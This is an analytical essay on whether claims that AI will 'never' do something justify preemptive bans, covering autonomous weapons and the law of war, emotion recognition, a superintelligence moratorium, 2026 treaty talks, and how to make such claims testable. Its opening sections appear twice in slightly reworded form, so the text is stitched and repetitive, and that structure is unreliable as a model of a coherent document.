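# Can claims about what AI will never do justify banning it in advance?

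## The argument from "never" to a ban

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that a state, or a group of states by treaty, adopts before the technology it covers is in general use. Campaigners have asked for preemptive bans on several applications of artificial intelligence (AI), and the European Union has enacted some. One recurring reason among many is an impossibility claim, a forecast that AI will never be able to do something important, however far the technology advances.

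An impossibility claim is not yet a case for prohibiting anything. Perhaps no machine will ever enjoy a meal, and nobody wants a law about it. Getting from "never" to a ban takes further steps, which advocates often leave unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI can never do X.
2. No use of the technology is acceptable unless the AI can do X.
3. If a technology has no acceptable use, states should prohibit it before it arrives, and should prohibit its development as well as its use.

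Conclusion: states should prohibit the technology now, including its development.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but a reader can reject any one of them and accept the others. Someone might agree that AI will never do X and still think the technology has good uses that don't require X. Someone else might accept the first two premises but want only a use ban, which forbids deployment but allows research.

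### Three cases

The longest-running dispute concerns autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a group of government experts who meet under a United Nations weapons treaty, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The claim is that AI will never be able to obey the rules of war, above all by telling soldiers from civilians. The ban that campaigners first sought covered development, production and use.

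Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signs. The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. Legislators cited doubts about the science, noting, for example, that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. Some critics make the stronger claim that a face does not carry enough information about a feeling, in which case a better camera or a larger dataset would not help. The prohibition is narrower than the conclusion above, since research on emotion recognition remains lawful.

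For superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at practically all intellectual tasks, X is staying under human control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is strictly a moratorium, because it would end when a stated condition is met, and it does not depend on the word "never". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has defended the stronger view that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. If he is right, the condition will never be met and the moratorium will be permanent. The third premise is also supported differently in this case. An army can build a weapon without using it, but building an uncontrollable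 superintelligence might already be the disaster, and a ban on using it would come too late.

Of the three, the weapons debate has the fullest paper trail, and both sides have put their positions in print with some care.

### Distinction and proportionality

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains two rules that anyone using a weapon must follow. The rule of distinction allows them to aim attacks at fighters and military objects but never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

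A scenario in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) involves both. An aircraft with no human operator finds what seems to be an enemy leader in a city. The first issue is distinction, which here means telling whether the person is the leader or a civilian who looks like him. This is harder in many recent wars because fighters wear no uniform and opposing forces have to identify them by what they do. Lawyers call such conduct "direct participation in hostilities" but have no agreed definition of it.

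Suppose the identification is correct and civilian cars are passing. The law forbids the strike if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage, not merely because someone may die. If a school bus then turns into the street, the expected harm jumps, and an attack that was lawful a few seconds ago may now be a crime. The military advantage can change too, since killing this leader may matter a great deal on one day of the war and very little a month later.

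There is no formula for the comparison, which the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman call one of "apples and oranges" in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They write that everyone recognises the extreme cases, and that some military lawyers judge the rest by reasoning from past situations.

### What Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a clinic at Harvard Law School, was the first major publication on these weapons from a nongovernmental body. It first hedges its central legal claim, saying that on "an initial evaluation" the weapons "would appear to be incapable of abiding by the key principles" of the law of war. By the end of the same chapter, it says without qualification that compliance takes "human qualities that they inherently lack". The press release, Human Rights Watch (2012), also has no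 hedge and says that the weapons "could not meet the requirements" of the law.

The word "inherently" turns a complaint about current robots into a claim of impossibility. Better sensors could fix a problem caused by poor ones, and Human Rights Watch did mention sensors, but it put more weight on an argument about intention. To tell a fighter without a uniform from a civilian, a soldier must judge what the person intends, and one way to do that is to understand the person's emotional state. According to Human Rights Watch, only a being with emotions can do this, and a machine has none. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognise the fear and the game and hold fire, but a robot might detect one person running at it and two who are armed. On this view, "technological fixes"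 could not solve the problem, and neither could human-like cognition, because the machine would still lack emotion and compassion.

The doubtful step is the claim that a machine must have emotions to recognise them. Human Rights Watch took it from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who held that a system without emotional states could not predict other people's emotions from its own. That is nearly true by definition, but such a system might still predict them another way, for instance by learning from many examples how parents move and shout when their children are in danger. A critic on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva complained of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and asked how much understanding of intentions the task takes, and how much of it soldiers typically have. The second question matters because frightened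 soldiers also shoot children, whereas the toy-gun story compares a bad robot with a good soldier.

Human Rights Watch considered a technical solution proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, called an "ethical governor". This program would estimate a strike's likely military effect and harm to civilians, combine those estimates with what the robot perceives, and permit fire only if the attack met every constraint and minimized collateral damage. Arkin thought it was too early to say whether this would work. Human Rights Watch had a more basic objection, that proportionality requires more than balancing quantities and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychology of human judgment.

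Human Rights Watch argued for banning development even if the research cannot succeed, because armies would probably field autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether machines could reach the necessary level of reasoning. Weapons that fail the legal test could then go into service anyway. This argument is the best support in these documents for the third premise. Steve Goose, then director of the group's arms division, added that the more countries invest in a technology, the harder it becomes to persuade them to give it up.

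### The softer claim of 2016

Four years later the claim was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies to sixteen objections, the first of which is that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the law. It answers that they "would likely be unable to comply reliably". The word "reliably" allows for a weapon that complies most of the time, and "likely" means that a reliably compliant weapon is considered improbable, whereas in 2012 it was considered impossible.

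The leading reason still concerns intention. Recognising a civilian or a surrendering soldier, the argument goes, requires reading subtle clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context, and humans can do this because they identify with other humans. This is in tension with the case against emotion recognition, because if faces are a poor guide to feelings, they are a poor guide for soldiers too. An advocate of both bans has to say that human observers rely mostly on context, and then explain why a machine could not use it as well.

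Human Rights Watch then argues that programmers, who must instruct a machine in advance, cannot anticipate every contingency of a battlefield. A commander cannot fix this by weighing proportionality before sending the weapon out, because the legal test depends on conditions at the moment of attack. The commander would be relying on a manufacturer's forecast of how the machine will behave later, somewhere else. This argument is strong against robots that follow a rule written for each situation. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, a possibility Anderson and Waxman had already raised for both distinction and proportionality. Part of it still applies to those systems, because whoever trains them cannot test them beforehand in every place they will be used.

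The last reason concerns the legal standard. Courts and armed forces judge proportionality by asking whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Reasonableness has no objective definition, depends on the situation, and involves ethical weighing. Human Rights Watch concludes that machines would struggle to meet the standard, and adds that many people would object to the idea that machines "could or should" make moral determinations at all. Better engineering might answer the objection that machines could not make them, which belongs to the argument's first premise, but the objection that machines should not would remain even if generals found no fault with a machine's decisions.

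Human Rights Watch had softened its claim by 2016, but it still wanted a treaty against development, production and use, as it had in 2012. If the first premise says only that AI will *probably* never do X *reliably*, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises as they stand. Human Rights Watch relied partly on other objections, about human dignity and about who would answer for unlawful killings, and partly on shifting the burden of proof. It argued that it is "not credible to assume a solution will be found", and so it would be unwise to proceed as if one will be. That may be good advice about acting under uncertainty, and it is related to the precautionary principle, but it is a different argument from the one about inherent limits.

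### Anderson and Waxman's reply

In a 2013 essay published by the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, Anderson and Waxman challenge the strong claim that machines will never satisfy the law of war, however much time passes or technology improves. They suspect that some who hold this view are motivated by a moral premise, that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to decide on a killing. But advocates present the claim as a fact about the future of technology, so Anderson and Waxman treat it as "mostly empirical". They compare it to a prediction that no weapon will ever pass an "ethical Turing Test", which a machine passes if an observer who sees only the behaviour of a hidden human and a hidden machine cannot tell which is which.

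They grant that it is "quite possible" that no autonomous weapon will ever pass, but they deny that anybody can know this. "No basis exists for such sweeping conclusions about the future of technology," they write. Their reason is that research on autonomous decision-making by machines was only a couple of decades old when they wrote.

This is a fair demand for evidence, but it is not evidence for the opposite view. A field's youth is as much a reason to doubt its promises as to doubt its critics. Anderson and Waxman are mostly careful about this. They sketch how a programmer might begin on distinction, with a list of plainly lawful targets, such as people firing at the robot, from which the system would generalise. For proportionality, the machine would estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, and compare the balance with some threshold for "excessive". They then say that engineers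 are "a long way off, even in basic conceptualizing", from doing this well among civilians. They are less careful elsewhere, when they call the spread of automation in weapons "inevitable". That is also a sweeping conclusion about the future of technology, although it concerns what armies will adopt and not how well the technology will perform.

They do more damage, I think it is fair to say, to the second premise than to the first.

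## The argument from "never" to a ban

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that a state, or a group of states by treaty, adopts before the technology it covers is in general use. Campaigners have asked for preemptive bans on several applications of artificial intelligence (AI), and the European Union has enacted some. Among the many reasons campaigners give, a recurring one is an impossibility claim, which is a forecast that AI will never be able to do some important thing, however far the technology advances.

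An impossibility claim is not yet a case for prohibiting anything. Perhaps no machine will ever enjoy a meal, and nobody wants a law about it. Getting from "never" to a ban takes further steps, which advocates often leave unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI can never do X.
2. No use of the technology is acceptable unless the AI can do X.
3. If a technology has no acceptable use, states should prohibit it before it arrives, and should prohibit its development as well as its use.

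Conclusion: states should prohibit the technology now, including its development.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion, but a reader can reject any one of them and keep the others. Someone might agree that X is out of reach and still think the technology has good uses that don't require X. Someone else might accept the first two premises and want only a use ban, which forbids deployment but leaves research legal.

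### Three cases

The longest-running dispute concerns autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a group of government experts who meet under a United Nations weapons treaty, describes these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The "never" claim here is that AI will never obey the rules of war, above all the requirement to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Campaigners first sought a ban on developing, producing and using these weapons.

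Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signs. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. The legislators cited doubts about the science, including that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. Some critics make the stronger claim that a face does not carry enough information about a feeling. If they are right, a better camera or a larger dataset would not help. The prohibition is narrower than the conclusion above, since research on emotion recognition remains lawful.

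In the case of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at practically all intellectual tasks, X is staying under human control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Strictly, this is a moratorium, a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, and it does not depend on the word "never". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has defended the stronger view that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. If he is right, the condition will never be met and the moratorium will be permanent. The third premise also needs a different justification here. An army can build a weapon without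 using it, but building an uncontrollable superintelligence might itself be the disaster, in which case a ban on using it would come too late.

Of the three, the weapons debate has the fullest paper trail, and both sides have put their positions in print with some care.

### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, matter most here. Distinction requires a force to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality requires that the civilian harm an attacker expects not be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates.

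Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes an aircraft with no human operator that finds what seems to be an enemy leader in a city. Under the principle of distinction, it must first determine whether this is the leader or a civilian who looks like him. In many recent wars, making this distinction is harder because fighters wear no uniform and opposing forces have to identify them by what they do. Lawyers call this conduct "direct participation in hostilities", but they have no agreed definition of it.

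Suppose the identification is correct, but civilian cars are passing. The law allows some risk of civilian deaths, but it forbids the strike if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a school bus then turns into the street, the expected harm jumps, and an attack that was lawful a few seconds earlier may become unlawful. The military advantage changes too, since killing this leader may matter a great deal on one day of the war and very little a month later.

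There is no formula for the comparison. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman call it "apples and oranges" in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They write that people can recognise the extreme cases, and that some military lawyers judge the rest by reasoning from past situations.

### What Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a clinic at Harvard Law School, was the first major publication on these weapons from a nongovernmental body. It is tentative at first about its central legal claim, saying that on an initial evaluation the weapons "would appear to be incapable of abiding by the key principles" of the law of war. By the end of the same chapter, it says without qualification that compliance requires "human qualities that they inherently lack". The press release, Human Rights Watch (2012), also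 says without qualification that the weapons "could not meet the requirements" of the law.

The word "inherently" turns a complaint about current robots into a claim of impossibility. If the problem were poor sensors, better sensors would fix it. Human Rights Watch did mention sensors, but it put more weight on an argument about intention. It argued that a soldier must judge what a person intends in order to tell a fighter without a uniform from a civilian. One way to do this is to understand the person's emotional state, which, on this argument, only a being with emotions can do, and a machine has none. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier recognises the fear and the game, and holds fire, but a robot might register one person running at it and two more with guns. On this view, neither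 "technological fixes" nor human-like cognition could close the gap, because the machine would still lack emotion and compassion.

The doubtful step is the claim that a system must have emotions to recognise them. Human Rights Watch took it from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who held that a system without emotional states could not predict other people's emotions from its own. That is nearly true by definition, but it does not rule out predicting them some other way, for instance by learning from many examples how parents move and shout when their children are in danger. A critic on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva complained of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and asked how much understanding of intentions the task requires and how much soldiers typically have. The question about soldiers matters because the toy-gun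 story compares a bad robot with a good soldier, when the fair comparison is with actual soldiers, some of whom are exhausted or afraid.

Human Rights Watch considered a technical answer, the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. This program would estimate a strike's likely military effect and likely harm to civilians, combine those estimates with the robot's sensor data, and permit fire only if the attack met every constraint and minimized collateral damage. Arkin himself thought it was too early to say whether this would work. Human Rights Watch objected more fundamentally that proportionality requires more than balancing quantities, and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychology of human judgment.

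Human Rights Watch gave a reason to ban development even if the research cannot succeed, and it is the best support the organization offered for the third premise. Advanced militaries would probably field autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether machines could reach the necessary level of reasoning. The danger, on this account, is that weapons will go into service even though they fail the legal test. Steve Goose, then director of the organization's arms division, added that the more countries invest in a technology, the harder it becomes to persuade them to give it up.

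### The softer claim of 2016

Four years later, Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) made a weaker claim. The first of its replies to sixteen objections addresses the possibility that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the law, and says that they "would likely be unable to comply reliably". "Likely" makes reliable compliance improbable, whereas the 2012 wording made it impossible, and "reliably" means that a weapon that complies most of the time no longer refutes the claim.

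The leading reason still concerns intention. The argument is that recognizing a civilian or a surrendering soldier requires reading subtle clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context, and that humans can do this because they identify with other humans. This is in tension with the case against emotion recognition, because if faces are a poor guide to feelings, they are a poor guide for soldiers too. Anyone who supports both bans has to say that human observers rely mostly on context, and then explain why a machine could not use it as well.

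Human Rights Watch also argues that programmers, who must instruct a machine in advance, cannot anticipate everything that may happen on a battlefield. A commander cannot solve this by weighing proportionality before deploying the weapon, it argues, because proportionality depends on the circumstances at the moment of attack. The commander would be relying on a manufacturer's forecast of how the machine will behave later, somewhere else. This argument is strong against robots that follow a rule written for each situation. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, a possibility Anderson and Waxman had already raised for both distinction and proportionality. It still partly applies to those systems, because whoever trains them cannot test them beforehand in every place they will be used.

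The remaining reason is the legal standard itself. International courts and armed forces judge proportionality by asking whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Reasonableness has no objective definition, depends on the situation, and involves ethical weighing. Human Rights Watch concludes that machines would struggle to meet the standard, and adds that many people would object to the idea that machines "could or should" make moral determinations at all. Better engineering might answer the objection that machines could not make these determinations, which belongs to the first premise of the argument, but the objection that they should not would remain even if a machine's decisions always met the standard.

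Human Rights Watch still wanted a treaty against development, production and use in 2016, as it had in 2012, even though its claim had softened. But if the first premise is only that AI will *probably* never do X *reliably*, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises. Human Rights Watch relied in part on other objections, about human dignity and about who would answer for unlawful killings. It also shifted the burden of proof, arguing that it is "not credible to assume a solution will be found" and so it would be unwise to proceed as if one will be. That is advice about acting under uncertainty, related to the precautionary principle. It may be good advice, but it is a different argument from the one about inherent limits.

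### Anderson and Waxman's reply

Anderson and Waxman published their Hoover Institution essay three years before the softer version of the claim appeared, so they were responding to the strong version. It holds that machines will never satisfy the law of war, however much engineers improve them. Anderson and Waxman suspect that some people who believe this rely on a moral premise, that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to decide whether to kill someone. But advocates present the claim as a fact about the future of technology, so Anderson and Waxman treat it as "mostly empirical". They compare it to a prediction that no weapon will ever pass an "ethical Turing Test". A machine would pass if an observer who saw only its behaviour and a human's could not tell which was which.

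They grant that it is "quite possible" that no autonomous weapon will ever pass. But they argue that "no basis exists for such sweeping conclusions about the future of technology", because research on autonomous decision-making by machines was then only a couple of decades old.

This demand for evidence is fair, but it is not evidence for the opposite view, and the youth of a field is as much a reason to doubt its promises as to doubt its critics. Anderson and Waxman are mostly careful about this. They suggest that a programmer might begin on distinction with a list of plainly lawful targets, such as people firing at the robot, from which the system would generalise. For proportionality, the machine would estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, and compare the balance with some threshold for "excessive". They admit that engineers are "a long way off, even in basic conceptualizing",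 from doing this well among civilians. They are less careful when they call the spread of automation "inevitable", which is also a sweeping conclusion about the future of technology, although it concerns what armies will adopt and not how well the technology will perform.

Anderson and Waxman's objection to the second premise is stronger. An autonomous weapon can have a lawful use without being able to make the hardest judgments. It could shoot down incoming missiles, or hunt submarines where there are few or no civilians. Its designers could give it a crude fixed rule, such as never to fire if it detects a human within a certain distance of the target. They note that some weapons already in service were autonomous by the Pentagon's 2012 definition, including the American Patriot and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which defend against missiles under human supervision.

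Human Rights Watch replied in 2016 that one can nearly always describe a harmless use for a condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to cite the example of a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used cluster munitions widely in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This precedent is serious, but it is evidence about how armies behave once they own a weapon, and it does not depend on any claim about what AI cannot do.

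Anderson and Waxman also argue that soldiers misjudge targets out of fear, panic and vengeance, and that a ban would give up whatever machines might do to reduce such errors. They see human judgment in war as a means of protecting civilians, to be kept only as long as nothing protects civilians better. They still want states to develop common standards and to review each new weapon's legality while its design is easy to change.

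### Where the weapons talks stand

Governments have discussed the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but have not settled it. The 128 countries that have ratified the treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The expert group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025).

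Supporters of a treaty hoped to do better at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A draft by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru provided for fifteen days of negotiations on a treaty text in each of the next two years, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the conference opened, warns that failure to act would leave civilians exposed to "rapidly advancing military technologies". Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported majority support for a treaty.

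When the conference ended on Saturday, 21 November, states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports the same outcome and attributes it to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty.

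Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of the final night. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his record of the drafting is specific. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes a step beyond collecting elements, but it remains open whether the instrument will bind anyone or prohibit anything.

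Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. A ban adopted now would still precede widespread use, but the time left for a preemptive ban is shrinking.

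## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Anderson and Waxman read the claim that machines will never satisfy the law of war as a forecast, which some future machine could prove false. But some people who make the claim mean that it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if it always chose lawful targets, and others mean that nothing a machine does counts as judgment. A better machine would not change either group's mind. So before looking for evidence on an impossibility claim, a reader should ask what would refute it. The answer depends on the kind of claim, and five kinds come up in arguments about AI.

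### Five kinds of "cannot"

Some impossibility claims rest on a mathematical proof. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses one by Bruce Edmonds, who built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. No experiment can refute a valid proof, so a critic has to show that the proof contains a mistake or that its assumptions do not fit the machines people want to build.

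Conceptual claims are about what a thing must be like for a word to apply to it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for example, argues that an algorithm cannot be a moral agent. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, she reasons that algorithms feel nothing, that something which feels nothing cannot value anything, and that something which values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. However well a machine behaved, its behavior would not refute this argument. An opponent has to deny one of the steps, for instance by arguing that a being can value things without feeling anything, or that some machines do feel. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes the related objection that the project of building ethics into machines presupposes a flawed understanding of ethics.

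Sometimes the claim is that the data don't contain what the AI is supposed to detect. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from 2020, when researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring "criminality" from a person's appearance "with no racial bias". Critics replied that a face contains no such information. To refute them, someone would have to measure criminality without looking at faces, then predict it from the faces of people the software had never seen. The measurement is the harder step, because court records show whom the police caught and the courts convicted. A program that predicted convictions from faces might only have learned which faces police and juries tend to suspect.

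Some claims about what AI will never do extrapolate from what present systems do badly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says that limitations, including those of current technology, suggest that automated systems "would never be able to approximate or surpass distinctly human abilities" at certain tasks. One system that approximated those abilities would refute the claim. Until somebody builds one, the claim is only as strong as the reason for thinking that the limits will last, and their existence today is a weak reason.

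Finally, some moral objections are worded as technical ones. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said, in a statement that Common Dreams reported, that autonomous weapons "cannot be programmed to give value to human life". But Human Rights Watch also holds that its concern about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors, so no improvement in their decisions would meet the objection. Its claim is that machines *should not* make such decisions, which only a moral argument can support or refute. If it is unclear whether a speaker is making this kind of claim, it helps to ask whether they would accept a flawless machine.

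### Impossible tasks and "Impossible AI"

Raji and colleagues made a coarser distinction. They sorted 283 reported failures of automated systems from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some systems failed because the engineers had done poor work, and others because the task was impossible. Raji and colleagues divide the impossible tasks into two groups.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls a task conceptually impossible when there is "no plausible connection between observable data and the proposed target", as in inferring criminality from faces. The label is a little confusing because it suggests a claim about the meaning of a word, like Véliz's, when the claim is that there is nothing to detect.

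Raji and colleagues call a task practically impossible when, for example, nobody has the data it requires. They illustrate this with predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur. But victims report some crimes less than others, and police find more crime where they patrol more, so the records partly reflect police activity. They conclude that accurate data "does not and will never exist".

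That claim goes further than their evidence. Police hear about most stolen cars, because insurers ask for a report, but about a much smaller share of sexual assaults, so how closely their records match the truth depends on the crime. Raji and colleagues also say that a task may be practically impossible for one set of developers but not for another. Medical records in the United States are fragmented and often wrong, partly because hospitals keep them with billing in mind. When IBM tried to build software to advise on cancer treatment, it used synthetic patients instead of real ones in one instance, and the software made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. A country with complete records might not have this problem. Practical impossibility therefore depends as much on institutions as on AI, and anyone who says "never" has to explain why the institutions won't change.

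Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, made the idea into a category for regulators called "impossible AI", meaning systems that purport to perform a task no AI could ever perform. His main examples are software that predicts emotion or personality, crime, and gender or sexuality, and his reasons differ between them. He holds that criminality is not a valid human trait, and that sexuality is real but nobody can read it from the body. If criminality is not a trait, no measurement of it could be correct, so there is nothing to test a prediction against. A well-designed experiment could at least test the claim about sexuality.

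Sharma treats the list as provisional. He warns that the classifications may be contentious, accepts other authors' examples for now without arguing for them, and ends by asking whether "Impossible AI" is the correct term and which systems it should cover. He also considers this uncertainty one obstacle to regulation. Many people in research and industry see the variability of emotional expression as "a hurdle, not a wall", and opinions about whether predictive policing works tend to depend on opinions about the police.

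Sharma, like Raji and colleagues, therefore recommends that regulators focus on whether a product works. This is good advice for products already on sale. A regulator can test whether such a product works, and gains little by trying to prove the much stronger claim that no such product could ever work. Advocates of a preemptive ban often have no product to test, or only an early one, so they depend far more on how they word the claim.

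### Finding the part that could be wrong

Armstrong and colleagues treat impossibility claims as predictions. Their example is the law of conservation of energy, which implies that every perpetual-motion machine anyone builds will fail. The procedure is to work out what people who accept a claim should expect to see, and how that differs from what people who reject it should expect.

Edmonds's proof that there is no universal intelligence does not rule out AI altogether, though it may seem to at first. The proof allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing that anyone feared or hoped for. Extracting a testable claim often leaves a weaker one like this, but one that is more likely to be true.

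Someone restating a claim to make it testable can easily cheat by stretching it into one that is simpler to attack. Armstrong and colleagues note that this is among the opening tricks in Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments. They recommend looking for the most reasonable version of the claim that evidence could refute, even if the original author would not have put it that way.

Their other procedure is to write out the assumptions the claim depends on, including any the author never noticed. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that AI is impossible. According to Armstrong and colleagues, he assumed that a real program on a real computer would behave like an ideal logical system rather than a fallible person. They do not say whether he was right, only that this is one of the real points of disagreement. Once such an assumption is stated, people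 can investigate it directly, and readers can better judge whose expertise to trust. Armstrong and colleagues call this procedure "more an art than a science" and admit that there is little published guidance on how to do it.

### One claim, three versions

"A machine cannot judge proportionality" is a good claim to practise on, because it can mean at least three things:

(a) A machine will not match the verdicts of experienced commanders on a set of cases.

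(b) A machine will not match their verdicts in conditions that nobody foresaw.

(c) A machine will not reach its verdicts through human understanding.

Version (a) is the easiest to test. Researchers could describe a few hundred possible attacks, ask experienced commanders which ones would cause excessive civilian harm, and give the same cases to a machine that had not seen the answers. This test assumes that the commanders agree with one another.

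*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) found that experts and military officers did not converge on how much harm to civilians is legitimate in war, though they understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. Israeli officers, for example, tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained that calculating the permitted number of civilian casualties would require multiplying a target's military value by some coefficient, and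 "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

A machine that matched the Israeli officers would therefore be too strict by the American officers' standard. Version (a) has to become something like the claim that a machine will always disagree with commanders more than they disagree with one another. Since commanders disagree a lot, a machine would not have to be very good to refute this claim, and a confident "never" looks hard to defend. But for the same reason, passing the test would be less reassuring than it sounds. Statman and colleagues conclude that the disagreement casts doubt on how well the principle protects civilians even when humans apply it in good faith.

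The tests that researchers have given to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, measure knowledge of the rules rather than the ability to apply them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and the best model averaged 95.4%. One question is about the main constraint on an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Answering does not require judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Many of the models were far from the state of the art when the results appeared, but even a perfect score would show only that a model knew the rule, and the officers in the proportionality study knew it too.

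*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer, because it has models choose targets in simulated conflicts. It measures how often a model strikes purely civilian targets, which appears to violate the rule of distinction, and how often it strikes dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and armed forces. Whether a dual-use strike is lawful depends partly on proportionality. Counting these strikes therefore shows how often a model's choices call for a proportionality judgment, but not how good that judgment would be.

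Human Rights Watch makes its best case for version (b). In 2012 it said that a robot was highly unlikely to be ready in advance for the "infinite number of scenarios" it might face, and in 2025 it doubted that designers could make weapons that weigh harm against advantage "in unanticipated situations". Raji and colleagues cite some evidence of the general problem. Image-recognition models that engineers had tested on artificially distorted pictures still performed poorly with real changes in lighting or pose.

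*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) extends this worry to the AI that armies already use to suggest and rank targets. Companies mostly test their models in static conditions, but in a war a model's output reaches hurried operators under a chain of command. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators have to test that whole arrangement. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. These tools only advise humans, but an autonomous weapon would also have to work quickly and in places its makers did not choose.

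Nobody can write a test for conditions that nobody foresaw, but testers can imitate one. After engineers finish the system, people who had no part in building it would choose the terrain, the broken sensors and the enemy's tricks. Human commanders should face the same surprises, because no human can handle every situation either. A machine that did as well as the commanders in many such trials would be strong evidence against (b), although it might still fail in the next war. Claim (b) most directly supports a demand for proof before deployment, which is what Shoker and Dorsey want from states. This demand is much weaker than a claim about what AI will never do.

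Version (c) is about how the machine arrives at its answer. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing about military AI in June, objected to "the substitution of statistical inference for the qualitative judgments" that the law demands. If a machine passed every test of (a) and (b), in conditions chosen by its critics, someone who believes (c) would have no reason to stop believing it, because (c) objects to the machine's use of statistics and doesn't imply that its verdicts will be wrong. Bad verdicts would not confirm (c) either, since people with ordinary human understanding also get these cases wrong.

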